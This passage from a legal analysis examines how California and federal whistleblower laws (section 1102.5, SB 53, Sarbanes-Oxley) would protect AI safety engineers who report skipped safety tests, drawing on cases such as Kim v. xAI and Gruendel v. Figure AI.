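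The rules that make the broken promise she reported a violation are more vulnerable to federal preemption. If federal law blocked California from enforcing the duty to follow a framework, she would find it much harder to report a breach. The FRONTIER Act would impose the same duty on large developers under federal law, and section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so her email would eventually be as well protected as before. The act would also cover some companies that SB 53 does not require to have a framework. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. If Congress also passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, engineers in every state could report a broken framework as a violation of federal law.

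But the federal duty would begin only a year after the FRONTIER Act became law, and the bill sets no similar delay for its limits on the states. The bill blocks "new substantive obligations", and a court might decide that this does not include duties California had already imposed. If the court decided that those duties were blocked too, the engineer's employer could go a year with no statute requiring it to follow its own framework, and she would again have to argue that the missing test deceived consumers.

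## How sure and how right the worker must be

The engineer would not have to prove that the missing test deceived consumers. Section 1102.5, SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley all protect a worker whose report turns out to be wrong, provided she reasonably believed it was right. She must have believed the report herself, and a reasonable person with the same knowledge and training could have believed it.

An engineer who expects to lose her job and invents a safety complaint to protect herself fails the first half of this test, even if the complaint turns out to be accurate. A worker who sincerely thinks that every AI release is a crime fails the second half.

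The first half could be harder for the engineer to meet than she expects. "I think this is dangerous" is good evidence that she believed there was a danger, but under a violation standard she must also have believed that the company was breaking a law. The company's lawyers will ask her under oath whether she did. If she answers that she never thought about the law, her claim under section 1102.5 becomes much weaker, although SB 53's protection for reports of danger could still help her. She probably doesn't need to have known which statute applied. A message to a friend that week saying "they can't just drop a test they promised the public" would be useful evidence of her belief.

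### What an expert should have known

The second half depends on who the worker is. In *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), the US Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board compared the worker with a reasonable person who had the same facts, training and experience. It cited a case in which a judge accepted that an employee with little education had reasonably relied on what the employer said, but added that a legal expert might have had to meet a higher standard. In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), the Fifth Circuit likewise judged a certified public accountant's belief from the viewpoint of an accounting expert.

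An expert has to meet a higher standard because she can rule out innocent explanations that a layperson would miss. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium, a salesperson might reasonably be alarmed, but a biologist should recognise that the answer comes from an undergraduate textbook. If the biologist has checked for innocent explanations and is still alarmed, her opinion carries more weight than the salesperson's.

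Most AI evaluators are experts on models but not on law, so a court should be more willing to excuse an evaluator for misreading consumer law than for misreading her own test results.

### The end of "definitively and specifically"

For several years from 2006, a reasonable belief was not enough under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Board also required a worker's report to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the laws the statute lists. The phrase came from nuclear cases, where courts had used it to limit the vague words "any other action", the words that divided the judges over Atchison's and Mackowiak's complaints.

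The two Parexel employees who had reported false trial data lost their case at first because of this requirement. An administrative judge dismissed their claims because their reports had not mentioned fraud, shareholders or the SEC. He also thought their allegations of fraud would remain speculative until an authority took enforcement action.

The Board revived the case in *Sylvester* and dropped the requirement. Courts had designed it for a vague clause in another statute, and the Board saw no reason to apply it to Sarbanes-Oxley, which names the laws it covers. The Board also held that a worker need not show each element of fraud, such as intent or a loss to investors, because Sarbanes-Oxley is meant to catch fraud early. A complaint about something trivial could still fail.

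Federal appeals courts mostly accepted the change. In *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch* (2013), the Third Circuit followed *Sylvester* in the case of an employee who had questioned his company's spending on lavish corporate events. According to the US Department of Labor's case law digest, *Protected Activity under the Whistleblower Protection Provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* (2015), the Sixth Circuit rejected the old standard in 2015, while the Fourth Circuit avoided the question in 2014 because the worker had lost on other grounds. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, wrote in 2015 that every appeals court to examine the issue had either deferred to the Board or tacitly approved its new standard.

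Judge Jordan, dissenting in *Wiest*, warned that if workers need not address any element of fraud, an ordinary query about an accounting mistake "turns the questioner into a SOX whistleblower, and that cannot be right". Zuckerman Spaeder's *Third Circuit Rejects Narrow Construction of Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Claim* quotes the passage. His worry resembles Jolly's about nuclear engineers, but the second half of the reasonable belief test already excludes many weak complaints.

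Christian Nielsen, who managed fire-safety engineers at the engineering company AECOM, alleged that one of them had let designs go out marked as approved without reviewing them. He told several managers in March and June 2011 and warned that he could not stay unless the company dealt with the problem. AECOM dismissed him on 23 June. Livingston (2014), writing for the Second Circuit in *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation*, agreed with the Board that the old requirement had no basis in the statute, partly because few employees have the training to recognise unlawful conduct. Nielsen still lost, because Livingston found that he had not plausibly alleged a reasonable belief that he was reporting a violation of any law on the list.

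An AI evaluator could easily end up in Nielsen's position. If her company recorded a biological-weapons test as passed when nobody had run it, she would know about a false record and a serious safety problem, but she might not know whether any investor had been deceived.

Livingston also doubted that *Sylvester* was right to ignore the elements of fraud entirely, and thought that a worker's belief could not be "wholly untethered" from the listed laws. Her opinion may hold up better than the Third Circuit's, which followed the Board because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Livingston, however, found the Board's main argument persuasive on its merits.

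The elements of shareholder fraud still matter in California's federal courts. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit said that a worker's theory of such fraud must at least approximate them, and in 2026 Beeler dismissed Baig's claims against Meta partly because he had not given facts to support those elements. *Sylvester* may therefore not have removed this obstacle for staff at a listed AI company in California.

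### A worker who misread the law

Manuel Contreras, a forklift driver at Green Thumb Produce, discovered that the company paid him less than colleagues who did similar work. He thought this was illegal, and a deputy labor commissioner told him it might be and referred him to California's Equal Pay Act. He printed seven pages of questions and answers about the act from an official website and showed them to his co-workers. His manager took him to the head of human resources, who refused him a raise and sent him home. When he came back the next day, a security guard told him he no longer had a job.

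Contreras had misunderstood the act, which forbids unequal pay only when the difference is based on sex, race or ethnicity. He admitted at trial that he did not think any of these explained his lower pay. The jury awarded him more than $170,000, but the trial judge threw out the whistleblower part of the verdict because the kind of violation Contreras described could not have occurred.

In December 2025 the California Court of Appeal restored Contreras's whistleblower claim. Section 1102.5 requires only "reasonable cause" to believe there was a violation, the judges explained in a passage quoted in Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*. They acknowledged that trained lawyers would have read the questions and answers correctly, but said a layperson could easily misread them, especially after an official had told him there might be a violation.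 Contreras had left school after the tenth grade, according to the National Law Review.

He had not been certain either. He told the jury that he believed there "might" be a violation, and that was enough.

The judges still required a mistaken worker to "point to some legal foundation" for the suspicion, and a worker cannot rely on a law that does not exist. An engineer who believes that SB 53 requires a biological-weapons test before every release is wrong, because the act requires a large developer to follow its own framework. But she has misread a real law, so Contreras's case should help her. It would not help a colleague who assumes that there must be some law against dangerous AI.

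The worker's belief must also be reasonable, and a jury usually decides whether it is. The appeal judges conceded that another jury could have decided against Contreras. An in-house lawyer who made the same mistake would have found it much harder to show that the belief was reasonable, and so might an engineer whose only source was an angry social media post.

Contreras really did earn less for similar work, but the engineer could be wrong about her facts. An outside laboratory might already have run the biological-weapons test, and nobody had told her. Her belief could still be reasonable if the test was missing from the release checklist. It would be harder to defend if the result had been in a shared folder she used every day.

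### Harm that has not happened yet

AI safety complaints are often predictions, which makes them harder to fit under a violation standard. Compare three messages to a manager:

- "On Monday we released the model without the test our framework promises."
- "On Friday we will release the model without the test our framework promises."
- "We are cutting so many tests that sooner or later one of our models will help someone build a weapon."

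In the Monday message, the engineer reports something that has already happened. If the company is a large developer under SB 53, the engineer only has to reasonably believe that the company promised the test in its framework and that nobody ran it.

The Friday message closely resembles the example email. In *Sylvester* the Board held that a worker can report a violation before it happens if she reasonably believes that it is "likely to happen" and bases that belief on facts she knows. The Third Circuit agreed, as Crowell & Moring's *Third Circuit Upholds Reduced Pleading Requirements for SOX Whistleblowers* explains. A release date and a gap in the test schedule are such facts.

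Those decisions concern Sarbanes-Oxley. Under section 1102.5, as under SB 53, the company could object that nothing had happened yet when the engineer wrote. It could also point out that the section's rule on reports covers information that "discloses a violation", while its rule on refusing to take part covers an activity that "would result in" one. The company could argue from this difference that the legislature could have covered future violations in reports but chose not to. The engineer could again answer that the decision to skip the test already breaks the promise, and this still seems the stronger argument.

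The message about cutting tests is the hardest to protect. It doesn't mention a date or a particular release, and the crime it predicts may be committed by someone building a weapon rather than by the company.

The worker is most likely to be protected if a law forbids the poor practice itself. A factory worker who reports a missing machine guard does not have to predict an accident if a regulation requires the guard. AI workers outside the largest developers still have few such rules. Under a danger standard, the worker does not need such a rule but must describe a specific danger, not just carelessness at the company.

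### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX could show how a California court treats a complaint about poor safety practice. Kim was an early engineer at xAI and now heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) on 9 June. Its claims about his warnings and dismissal are allegations.

Kim alleges that he first complained in December 2024 that xAI was giving AI safety too few resources. In January 2025 he warned that Grok, the company's chatbot, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risk and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He was also studying bias in Grok, and in August he sent the legal department a report that found the model discriminated against certain racial groups. His supervisor, the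 xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, received a copy. Kim alleges that Ba had dismissed such concerns with the words "AI safety is useless".

Kim says he updated Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, on the project on 12 September and planned to present it to the company's leaders the following week. On the evening of 15 September, Ba allegedly told him that the project was "not working out" and dismissed him.

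His lawyers summarise his warnings as a prediction that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from promoting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks after Kim's dismissal, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to protect him. If it had applied, his warnings about biological weapons would have been close to what its danger standard covers, but his reports about bias would not have concerned a catastrophic risk. He would probably have counted as a covered employee at least from July 2025, when he says he joined the safety team full-time. Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect him either, because xAI was a private company when it dismissed him. He is relying mainly on section 1102.5, so he needs to have reasonably believed that he was reporting a violation of law.

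Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight name several laws, including 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), a federal statute that makes it a crime to give weapons instructions to someone the provider knows intends to use them for violence. The complaint's wording is broader than the statute's because it refers to users whom xAI "knew or had reason to know" had such plans. A company whose chatbot answers millions of strangers will rarely know what any one of them intends. After *Contreras*, a court could forgive an engineer for missing the statute's knowledge requirement. But Kim's warning was about what Grok could do, so he would also have to show that he reasonably thought such a crime had happened or was likely.

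He says his reports about bias described discrimination he had measured, not predicted, but it is less clear which law a biased chatbot breaks. His lawyers cite a California provision that no one should face discrimination in the design or use of AI systems. They describe it as public policy, however, and xAI will probably argue that it places no duty on private companies.

Consumer law may better connect Kim's complaint to a violation. He says he believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate. If the company made such claims while he had results showing otherwise, he had grounds to believe it was already breaking the law. xAI could reply that he complained to his managers about the model, not about what the company told customers.

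His lawyers also cite later scandals as proof that he was right. These are limited evidence, because the question is what he could reasonably believe when he complained. On 8 July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced antisemitic posts, which supports his August report but not what he said in January. The controversy over Grok's sexual images of real people followed his dismissal, so it cannot have informed any of his warnings.

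xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The case was then at its first stage, and eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* noted that no court had tested the claims.

### A 2 percent chance of catastrophe

Suppose an evaluator estimates a 2 percent chance that someone will use a new model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. She tells her manager, and the company dismisses her. The table shows how her legal position depends on what she is uncertain about.

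| What she believes | Violation standard | Danger standard |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 2 percent chance that someone uses the model in a mass-casualty attack | Not enough by itself | Arguable, if evidence supports the figure |
| The company will probably skip a test that its framework promises | Strong in California | Weak, unless she explains why the test matters |
| There is a 2 percent chance that the company has skipped the test | Too doubtful | Too doubtful |

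Under a violation standard, the 2 percent estimate does not help her much. Few people would call an event with a 2 percent chance likely, and even if her estimate were 60 percent, the attack would still be the attacker's crime. She would do better to report a promise the company is breaking, since she may be almost certain about that.

She could try to strengthen the prediction by looking at many releases together. If each carried an independent 2 percent chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack in 35 releases would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 percent. Combining risks this way can make a claim like Kim's "virtually guaranteed" reasonable even when no single disaster is likely. But such a claim is about the company's general practice, so she would still have to identify a law the company was breaking.

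A danger standard suits her better because she can be confident that a danger exists without expecting the attack to happen. Someone who says a bridge has a 2 percent chance of collapsing this year is reporting a serious danger, even though she expects the bridge to stand. Under the test from Chambers's case, likelihood is only one factor, and there is no minimum percentage.

SB 53's 50-person threshold applies to the toll of the attack itself, here 1,000 deaths. The company would therefore be wrong to argue that the risk falls below the threshold because the expected toll is only 20 deaths (2 percent of 1,000). Nobody knows yet whether a court will consider a 2 percent risk "material", but it would be odd to ignore one that could kill 1,000 people.

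The company would do better to argue that the model adds little to the risk. If the chance of such an attack would be 1.9 percent without the release, the model adds only a tenth of a percentage point. SB 53 covers only risks to which the developer's work materially contributes, so the evaluator should estimate how much the model adds to the risk.

She also needs a basis for the number. Suppose that in her tests, six out of ten beginners completed a difficult laboratory step with the model's help, and only one out of ten did so without it. Those results give another evaluator a reason to take the danger seriously, even though they don't produce a figure of exactly 2 percent. If she has no such results and admits under oath that she guessed, her training counts against her, because a reasonable evaluator would have known how weak the estimate was.

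Her colleagues may put the chance at 0.1 percent, a twentieth of her figure. Her belief can still be reasonable, because the test is whether a competent evaluator could have reached her estimate from the same evidence. In *Sylvester*, the Board quoted an opinion that a judge cannot settle this question without a trial if reasonable people could disagree. AI researchers disagree more about catastrophic risk than most experts do about anything in their field, so an evaluator who can show her evidence has a good chance of reaching trial.

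## What turns an email into a disclosure

A worker with good evidence of a violation can still lose a retaliation claim if her message didn't make clear that she was reporting a violation. That happened to Karl Wirth at Salesforce, whose messages complained only about timelines. An employer that cannot tell what a worker suspects has nothing to investigate, and it can hardly have punished her for reporting it.

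None of the American statutes that might cover the engineer's email requires her to use the word "whistleblower", cite a section number or call the company's conduct deceptive. But she has to give facts from which her manager could work out what she thinks is wrong. A bookkeeper who tells the finance director "we counted January's sales in December" has done that without mentioning securities law, because a finance director knows why the month matters.

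### Four drafts of the email

Suppose the engineer drafted several versions of her email before sending one to her manager. The table shows how California law would probably treat each version if her employer is a large developer under SB 53.

| Draft | What the manager learns | As a report of a violation | As a report of danger under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am uncomfortable with this launch." | She objects to something | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails |
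| "I don't think this model is safe enough to release on Friday." | She thinks the model is dangerous, but not why | Probably fails | Weak |
| "We are releasing on Friday without the biological-weapons test." | Which test is missing, and when the release is | Depends on what he knows about the framework | Weak |
| "We are releasing on Friday without the biological-weapons test our published framework promises. I think this is dangerous." | Which public promise the company is about to break, and that she sees a danger | Strong | Arguable |

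"Uncomfortable" could refer to the model, the price or the team having to work the weekend. If the engineer later testifies that she meant the missing test, the company will reply that her manager couldn't have known that.

An employee who writes that the model isn't safe enough identifies the subject but gives her manager no facts to check. He would naturally take her message as one side of the argument that comes before most releases.

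Suppose an employee's email states only the fact that a test is missing. A manager who helped write the framework will see the broken promise at once, and she can argue that she didn't need to spell it out, but a manager who joined the company last week may think she is asking for an optional extra. An email that also says the missing test breaks a promise in the framework works with either manager.

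Context can help a weakly worded complaint count as a disclosure. Suppose the manager had posted in the team's chat, "I know the framework promises the bio test, but we're going without it," and the engineer had replied that she was uncomfortable with the launch. A court would have good reason to read the two messages together. But the engineer would normally lose access to the chat on the day she was dismissed, so she would have to get the exchange from the company during the lawsuit.

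A question can also count as a disclosure, because "Didn't we promise to run this test?" gives the manager the same facts as a statement would. The company might say she was only asking for information, so she would be safer adding that she thinks the release breaks the promise.

Section 1102.5 does not require a written report. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, recommend that every AI whistleblower statute expressly cover spoken reports too. A spoken warning is harder to prove, so an engineer who has raised a problem in conversation would do well to repeat it in a short email the same day.

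### Telling a manager what he already knows

The manager in the example may have cancelled the test himself. Until 2023, that could have defeated the engineer's claim, because section 1102.5 protects "disclosing" information and California's appeals courts disagreed about whether a worker can disclose something to someone who already knows it.

In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a California Court of Appeal held that reporting information that is already known is not a protected disclosure. The judges relied on a dictionary definition of "disclose" as revealing something hidden, and on federal decisions about civil servants. They also thought that criticising wrongdoers directly does little to alert anyone who might fix the problem. Two years later, in *Hager v. County of Los Angeles*, another panel protected a worker even though a colleague had already reported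 the same wrongdoing. The panel reasoned that if only the first person to report were protected, workers would stay silent for fear that someone else had already reported.

In *Kolla's*, a bartender told a nightclub owner that he owed her wages. The Court of Appeal ruled against her because the owner already knew he hadn't paid her. The nightclub never defended itself, so the California Supreme Court appointed an unpaid lawyer to argue its side.

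Justice Goodwin Liu, writing for all seven justices, rejected the narrow reading. He noted that people often disclose what the other person can already see, as when Californians selling a house must disclose whether it has an oven or a gazebo. The section also protects reports to a colleague with authority to "correct" a violation, and a colleague can correct something she has known about for months. Legislative committees had used "report", "inform" and "complain" interchangeably since 1984, and in 2012 Congress had overturned the federal decisions that *Mize-Kurzman* relied on.

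Liu's practical arguments apply well to an AI company. A wrongdoer is often the person best placed to fix the problem, and a subordinate's complaint may persuade him to do it. When several people report the same violation, they also corroborate one another and are harder for the employer to ignore.

Dozens of people in a laboratory may see that a release checklist is missing a test. Under the narrow reading, a worker had less protection for raising a danger the more widely it was known inside the company. Now ten engineers can each send the manager the same complaint, and all ten have the same protection. The ruling interprets section 1102.5, but SB 53 also protects "disclosing" information, and a court would probably give the word the same meaning there.

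### Wrongdoing and disagreement about policy

The lawyer arguing the nightclub's side warned that a broad reading would turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu answered that a worker still needs reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law. He wrote that this requirement excludes "disagreements over discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics" and similar matters.

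*Mize-Kurzman* had made much the same distinction. A dean had sued her college district, and the appeal judges approved a jury instruction that a worker who criticises a policy as merely unwise or wasteful has not made a protected report. Liu disapproved the earlier decision only where it conflicted with his own, so this part still applies.

Whether an email is a disclosure or a disagreement depends on whether the law left the company a choice. A developer may normally release a model this Friday or next month, so an engineer who asks for two more weeks of testing is disagreeing with a business decision, even if later events prove her right. But a developer bound by a framework that requires a test before release has no such choice until someone runs the test.

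A vague framework makes this harder. Suppose the company has promised "adequate" testing and allows three days for it, which the engineer thinks is too short. Her complaint depends on what "adequate" means, so she would need something firmer than her own preference, such as a record showing that the company allowed six weeks for the same test last year and found serious problems in the fifth week.

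Disputes over computing resources follow the same pattern. Devin Kim's first alleged complaint at xAI, that the company gave AI safety too few resources, looks on its own like a budget dispute. A public promise can change that. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. A researcher on the team who just asked for more chips would have been arguing about money, but if she had written, "We told the public we would get a fifth, and we are getting far less," she would have been reporting a possible deception. OpenAI could have replied that it had given itself four years to keep the promise.

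Real messages often mix policy opinions with reportable facts, as in "I have said for months that we rush our releases, and now we are skipping the test we promised." The opinion does not stop the fact from counting as a disclosure. An engineer takes a greater risk by putting the fact on page nine of a strategy memo, where her manager can plausibly say he missed it.

An employer may also argue that a worker raised a violation only because she had lost an argument about the release date. Ganz and Koch report that employers often use such arguments about motive, and they want statutes to rule them out. Under section 1102.5 the argument should already fail. In *Kolla's*, Liu noted that the rule on reports has only one requirement about the worker's state of mind: she must have reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. An engineer who dislikes her manager can still meet that requirement.

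### When reporting problems is the job

Because the company pays the engineer to test models for dangerous abilities, it might argue that telling her manager about a missing test was just part of her job, and therefore not whistleblowing.

The argument has some force. An evaluator may file forty findings in a month, and if each one made her a whistleblower, her managers might hesitate to discipline her for anything. The company also asked for the findings, so it has less reason to resent them than to resent an accusation from someone in another department.

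Courts have accepted versions of the argument under some statutes. In *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), the federal appeals court that hears civil service cases held that government employees had no whistleblower protection for reporting wrongdoing through normal channels as part of their assigned duties. Congress largely reversed that rule in 2012, but employees whose main job is to investigate wrongdoing may still have to prove more than other employees.

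In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director had warned her employer that it might be breaking federal overtime rules. The Tenth Circuit rejected her retaliation claim because giving such warnings was her job. To gain protection, she would have had to step outside that role, for instance by filing or threatening to file a complaint against the company. Eleven years earlier, the same court had protected James Wells, the nuclear inspector, even though his job was also to find problems. That case fell under a different statute, which Congress had passed to make nuclear plants safer.

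The personnel director's rule would be perverse for a safety team. The people who know most about a model's dangers would have the least protection for talking about them, and could gain more only by becoming more hostile to the company. A salesperson who happened to discover the missing test would be better protected than the engineer whose job is to run it. Other requirements better address the worry about forty findings a month, since the evaluator still has to report a violation or danger and show that the company punished her for it.

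California's section 1102.5 protects a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", and New York's section 740 has a similar rule. SB 53 has no such wording, but its protection for reports of danger covers only employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would protect almost nobody if it excluded reports they made as part of their jobs.

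In *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board held that Sarbanes-Oxley could protect an internal auditor's reports even though auditing was her job, because nothing in the statute requires a worker to act outside her assigned duties. Federal judges don't have to follow the Board, but its reading fits a law that Congress passed after accounting scandals in which auditors and accountants were the people most likely to see the fraud.

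Laws in other states vary, and Ganz and Koch warn that employers there can still argue that safety researchers and red-teamers were "merely doing their job". They recommend that AI whistleblower laws protect reports made as part of someone's job on the same terms as any other report.

Even in California, a routine finding counts as a disclosure only if it conveys a suspected violation or a danger. Suppose the engineer uploads a spreadsheet showing that a model helped six out of ten beginners complete a difficult laboratory step. Her manager learns a test result, and he may assume someone else will decide what to do about it. If she adds, "This is above the limit in our framework, and the release is still set for Friday," he learns that the company is about to break the promise it made in that framework.

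Doing safety work is also different from reporting a safety problem. According to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), Kim claims that his efforts to put guardrails on Grok made him a target of xAI's leaders. Section 1102.5 protects people who disclose information or refuse to break the law, and building guardrails is neither. Kim will therefore need to show that they reacted to what he reported, such as his findings on racial bias, and not only that they disliked his project.

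### Gruendel v. Figure AI

A pending case raises most of these questions. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a California company that develops humanoid robots for factories and homes. He sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His account consists of allegations.

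Gruendel started at Figure in October 2024. He says he found in his first week that the company had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved a safety plan but told Gruendel that they disliked written product requirements. He replied that this was abnormal in machine safety and concerned him.

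In July 2025, Gruendel measured how hard one of the robots could hit and calculated that it produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The next day, a vice-president praised his work and told him he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year. Gruendel then warned Adcock in a Slack message that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury on humans". Adcock did not answer, so Gruendel told Edelberg that the company had to move staff away from the robots immediately. He says one robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in its steel door.

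Gruendel also told Figure's leaders that their handling of a product safety plan could look fraudulent. *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI* (Ngo, 2025) reports Gruendel's claim that the company had shown the plan to two potential investors and "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed.

Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings, and gave a change in business direction as the reason. After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

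*Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the French law firm DDG, lists his three claims, which rely on section 1102.5, the public policy rule, and Labor Code section 98.6. Section 98.6 protects complaints about working conditions and presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days.

Figure cannot defeat the claim under section 1102.5 by arguing that warning people about robots was Gruendel's job. It would gain nothing, either, by proving that Adcock and Edelberg already knew how strong the robots were. The harder question is what each warning conveyed:

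- **The Slack message about permanent injury** describes a danger, which section 1102.5 does not cover by itself.
- **The warning to move staff away** is stronger, because California requires employers to keep their workplaces safe. Edelberg did not need a citation to understand that the company might be failing to do so.
- **The objection about investors** comes closest to naming an offence, and section 1102.5 can cover it even though Figure is a private company.
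- **The complaint about written requirements** looks most like a professional disagreement about how to run an engineering team.

Workplace safety law applied to much of what Gruendel reported because the robots could hurt people in the building. That gives him an advantage over an AI evaluator, who usually has to find a different law. Gruendel might have had to do the same if he had warned only about robots in customers' homes.

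The case appears to be unresolved. There is no known ruling on whether Gruendel's warnings were protected activity, and *Leader spotlight*, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s December 2026 profile of Adcock, still lists the safety lawsuit among its subjects.

### What a report does not excuse

Legal protection for the email does not extend to everything else the engineer does about the same problem. If she sends the email and then locks her colleagues out of the release system, the company can discipline her for the lockout, much as the Ninth Circuit thought Mackowiak's employer could punish him for tagging a tool store without permission.

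Taking documents is a more common mistake. A worker who expects to be fired may copy everything she can reach, including model weights, source code or colleagues' personnel files that have nothing to do with her complaint. AI companies sue over such material. In August 2025 xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about Grok to bring to OpenAI (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). Li was not a whistleblower, but an employer could bring the same kind of claim against one who copied files she did not need.

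Courts are more sympathetic to a worker who takes only what supports her report. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank called BofI, copied bank documents while reporting suspected violations, and the bank sued him. In 2017 a federal judge let him argue that public policy protected him but required him to justify what he had taken. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million on his own claims against the bank.

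Federal trade secret law gives a worker immunity if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers a relevant test result she shows her own lawyer, but not a folder of model code she keeps at home in case it proves useful.

The engineer in the example has little reason to copy anything. The framework is public, and she can ask for her email and the test schedule once she sues. She can also write down from memory when she sent the email and who replied.

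## Proving that the complaint led to the punishment

An engineer who made a clear, well-founded report to the right person can still lose her case, because an employer may dismiss someone who has made a protected report for another reason. She has to show that someone involved in her dismissal knew about the email and that the email was a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the decision even if other causes mattered more. Under California law and Sarbanes-Oxley, the company can then try to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

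The company holds most of the evidence on these points, including the managers' messages, the drafts of the employee's reviews and the personnel files. At the start, she has her email, the date of her dismissal and whatever people said to her.

### Who knew about the report

The engineer's manager knew about the email, but he may not have made the decision. Suppose he told a vice-president that the engineer was "not a team player", and the vice-president dismissed her without knowing about the email.

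The jurors in Trevor Murray's case against the Swiss bank UBS asked the judge whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who contributed to it informally, even by declining to fight for him. She told them to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's report had affected the decision because of it. Under that instruction, the vice-president's ignorance of the engineer's email does not protect the company if the manager criticised her because of it. But if the vice-president chose her from a spreadsheet of salaries and nobody who knew about the email influenced the choice, her claim fails. Meta makes a similar argument against Attaullah Baig, saying he has not shown that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports.

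The employer must also have understood, or at least suspected, that it was receiving a report. Karl Wirth's case against Salesforce failed on this point. Marsha Kazarosian, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, told Berkman that a jury should have decided what Salesforce suspected. She argued that executives who had heard Wirth's repeated warnings about the launch might have realised that he was describing fraud. Her criticism has some force, because a judge who ends a case before trial is supposed to draw reasonable inferences in the worker's favour. The engineer's case would depend less on inference, because the email names the broken promise.

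### Lawson v. PPG and mixed reasons

Wallen Lawson looked after paint displays in Southern California hardware stores for PPG, a paint manufacturer. He alleged that in 2017 his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours no customer had ordered, so that the store would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended dismissing Lawson for poor performance, and PPG fired him.

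Lawson had often missed his sales targets, and PPG had put him on a performance improvement plan that spring. A federal judge ruled against him because he could not show that poor performance was a pretext, a false reason given to hide the real one. The judge used a test from discrimination law that many California courts also applied to whistleblowers.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), not the *Lawson* case about Fidelity's contractors, Justice Leondra Kruger explained for the California Supreme Court that this was the wrong test. Under it, a court looks for the one true reason for a dismissal, but an employer can have several. Since 2003, Labor Code section 1102.6 has required a worker to prove only that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor. The worker can win even if the employer's other reason was genuine. The court decided only how Lawson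 could prove retaliation, not whether PPG had retaliated against him.

The legal standard matters to AI safety staff because an evaluator may be difficult to work with and also right about a missing safety test. Under the older standard, the company could win by showing that it really did find her difficult. Under section 1102.6, it must also prove that it would have punished her even if she had not complained.

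### Murray v. UBS

Murray wrote research for UBS's clients about securities backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to work independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and in January he said the pressure was getting worse. The supervisor had given Murray a strong review, but two days before the January complaint he suggested that UBS either dismiss Murray or move him to the trading desk. The desk would not take him, and UBS dismissed him less than four weeks later.

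A jury found that UBS had violated Sarbanes-Oxley and awarded Murray $903,300. In 2022 the Second Circuit overturned the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. A worker must show that her report contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer was hostile towards her. The justices wrote that employers should not base such decisions on whistleblowing, "not even a little bit".

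Suppose the engineer's manager bears her no ill will but lets her go to spare the team more arguments about testing. He has still dismissed her because of her report, which is enough under Sarbanes-Oxley. It should be enough in California too, although Kruger wrote in *Lawson* that section 1102.6 requires retaliatory intent. The two rulings probably conflict less than their wording suggests. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Murray*, added that a worker must still show that the employer meant to treat her differently because of her report.

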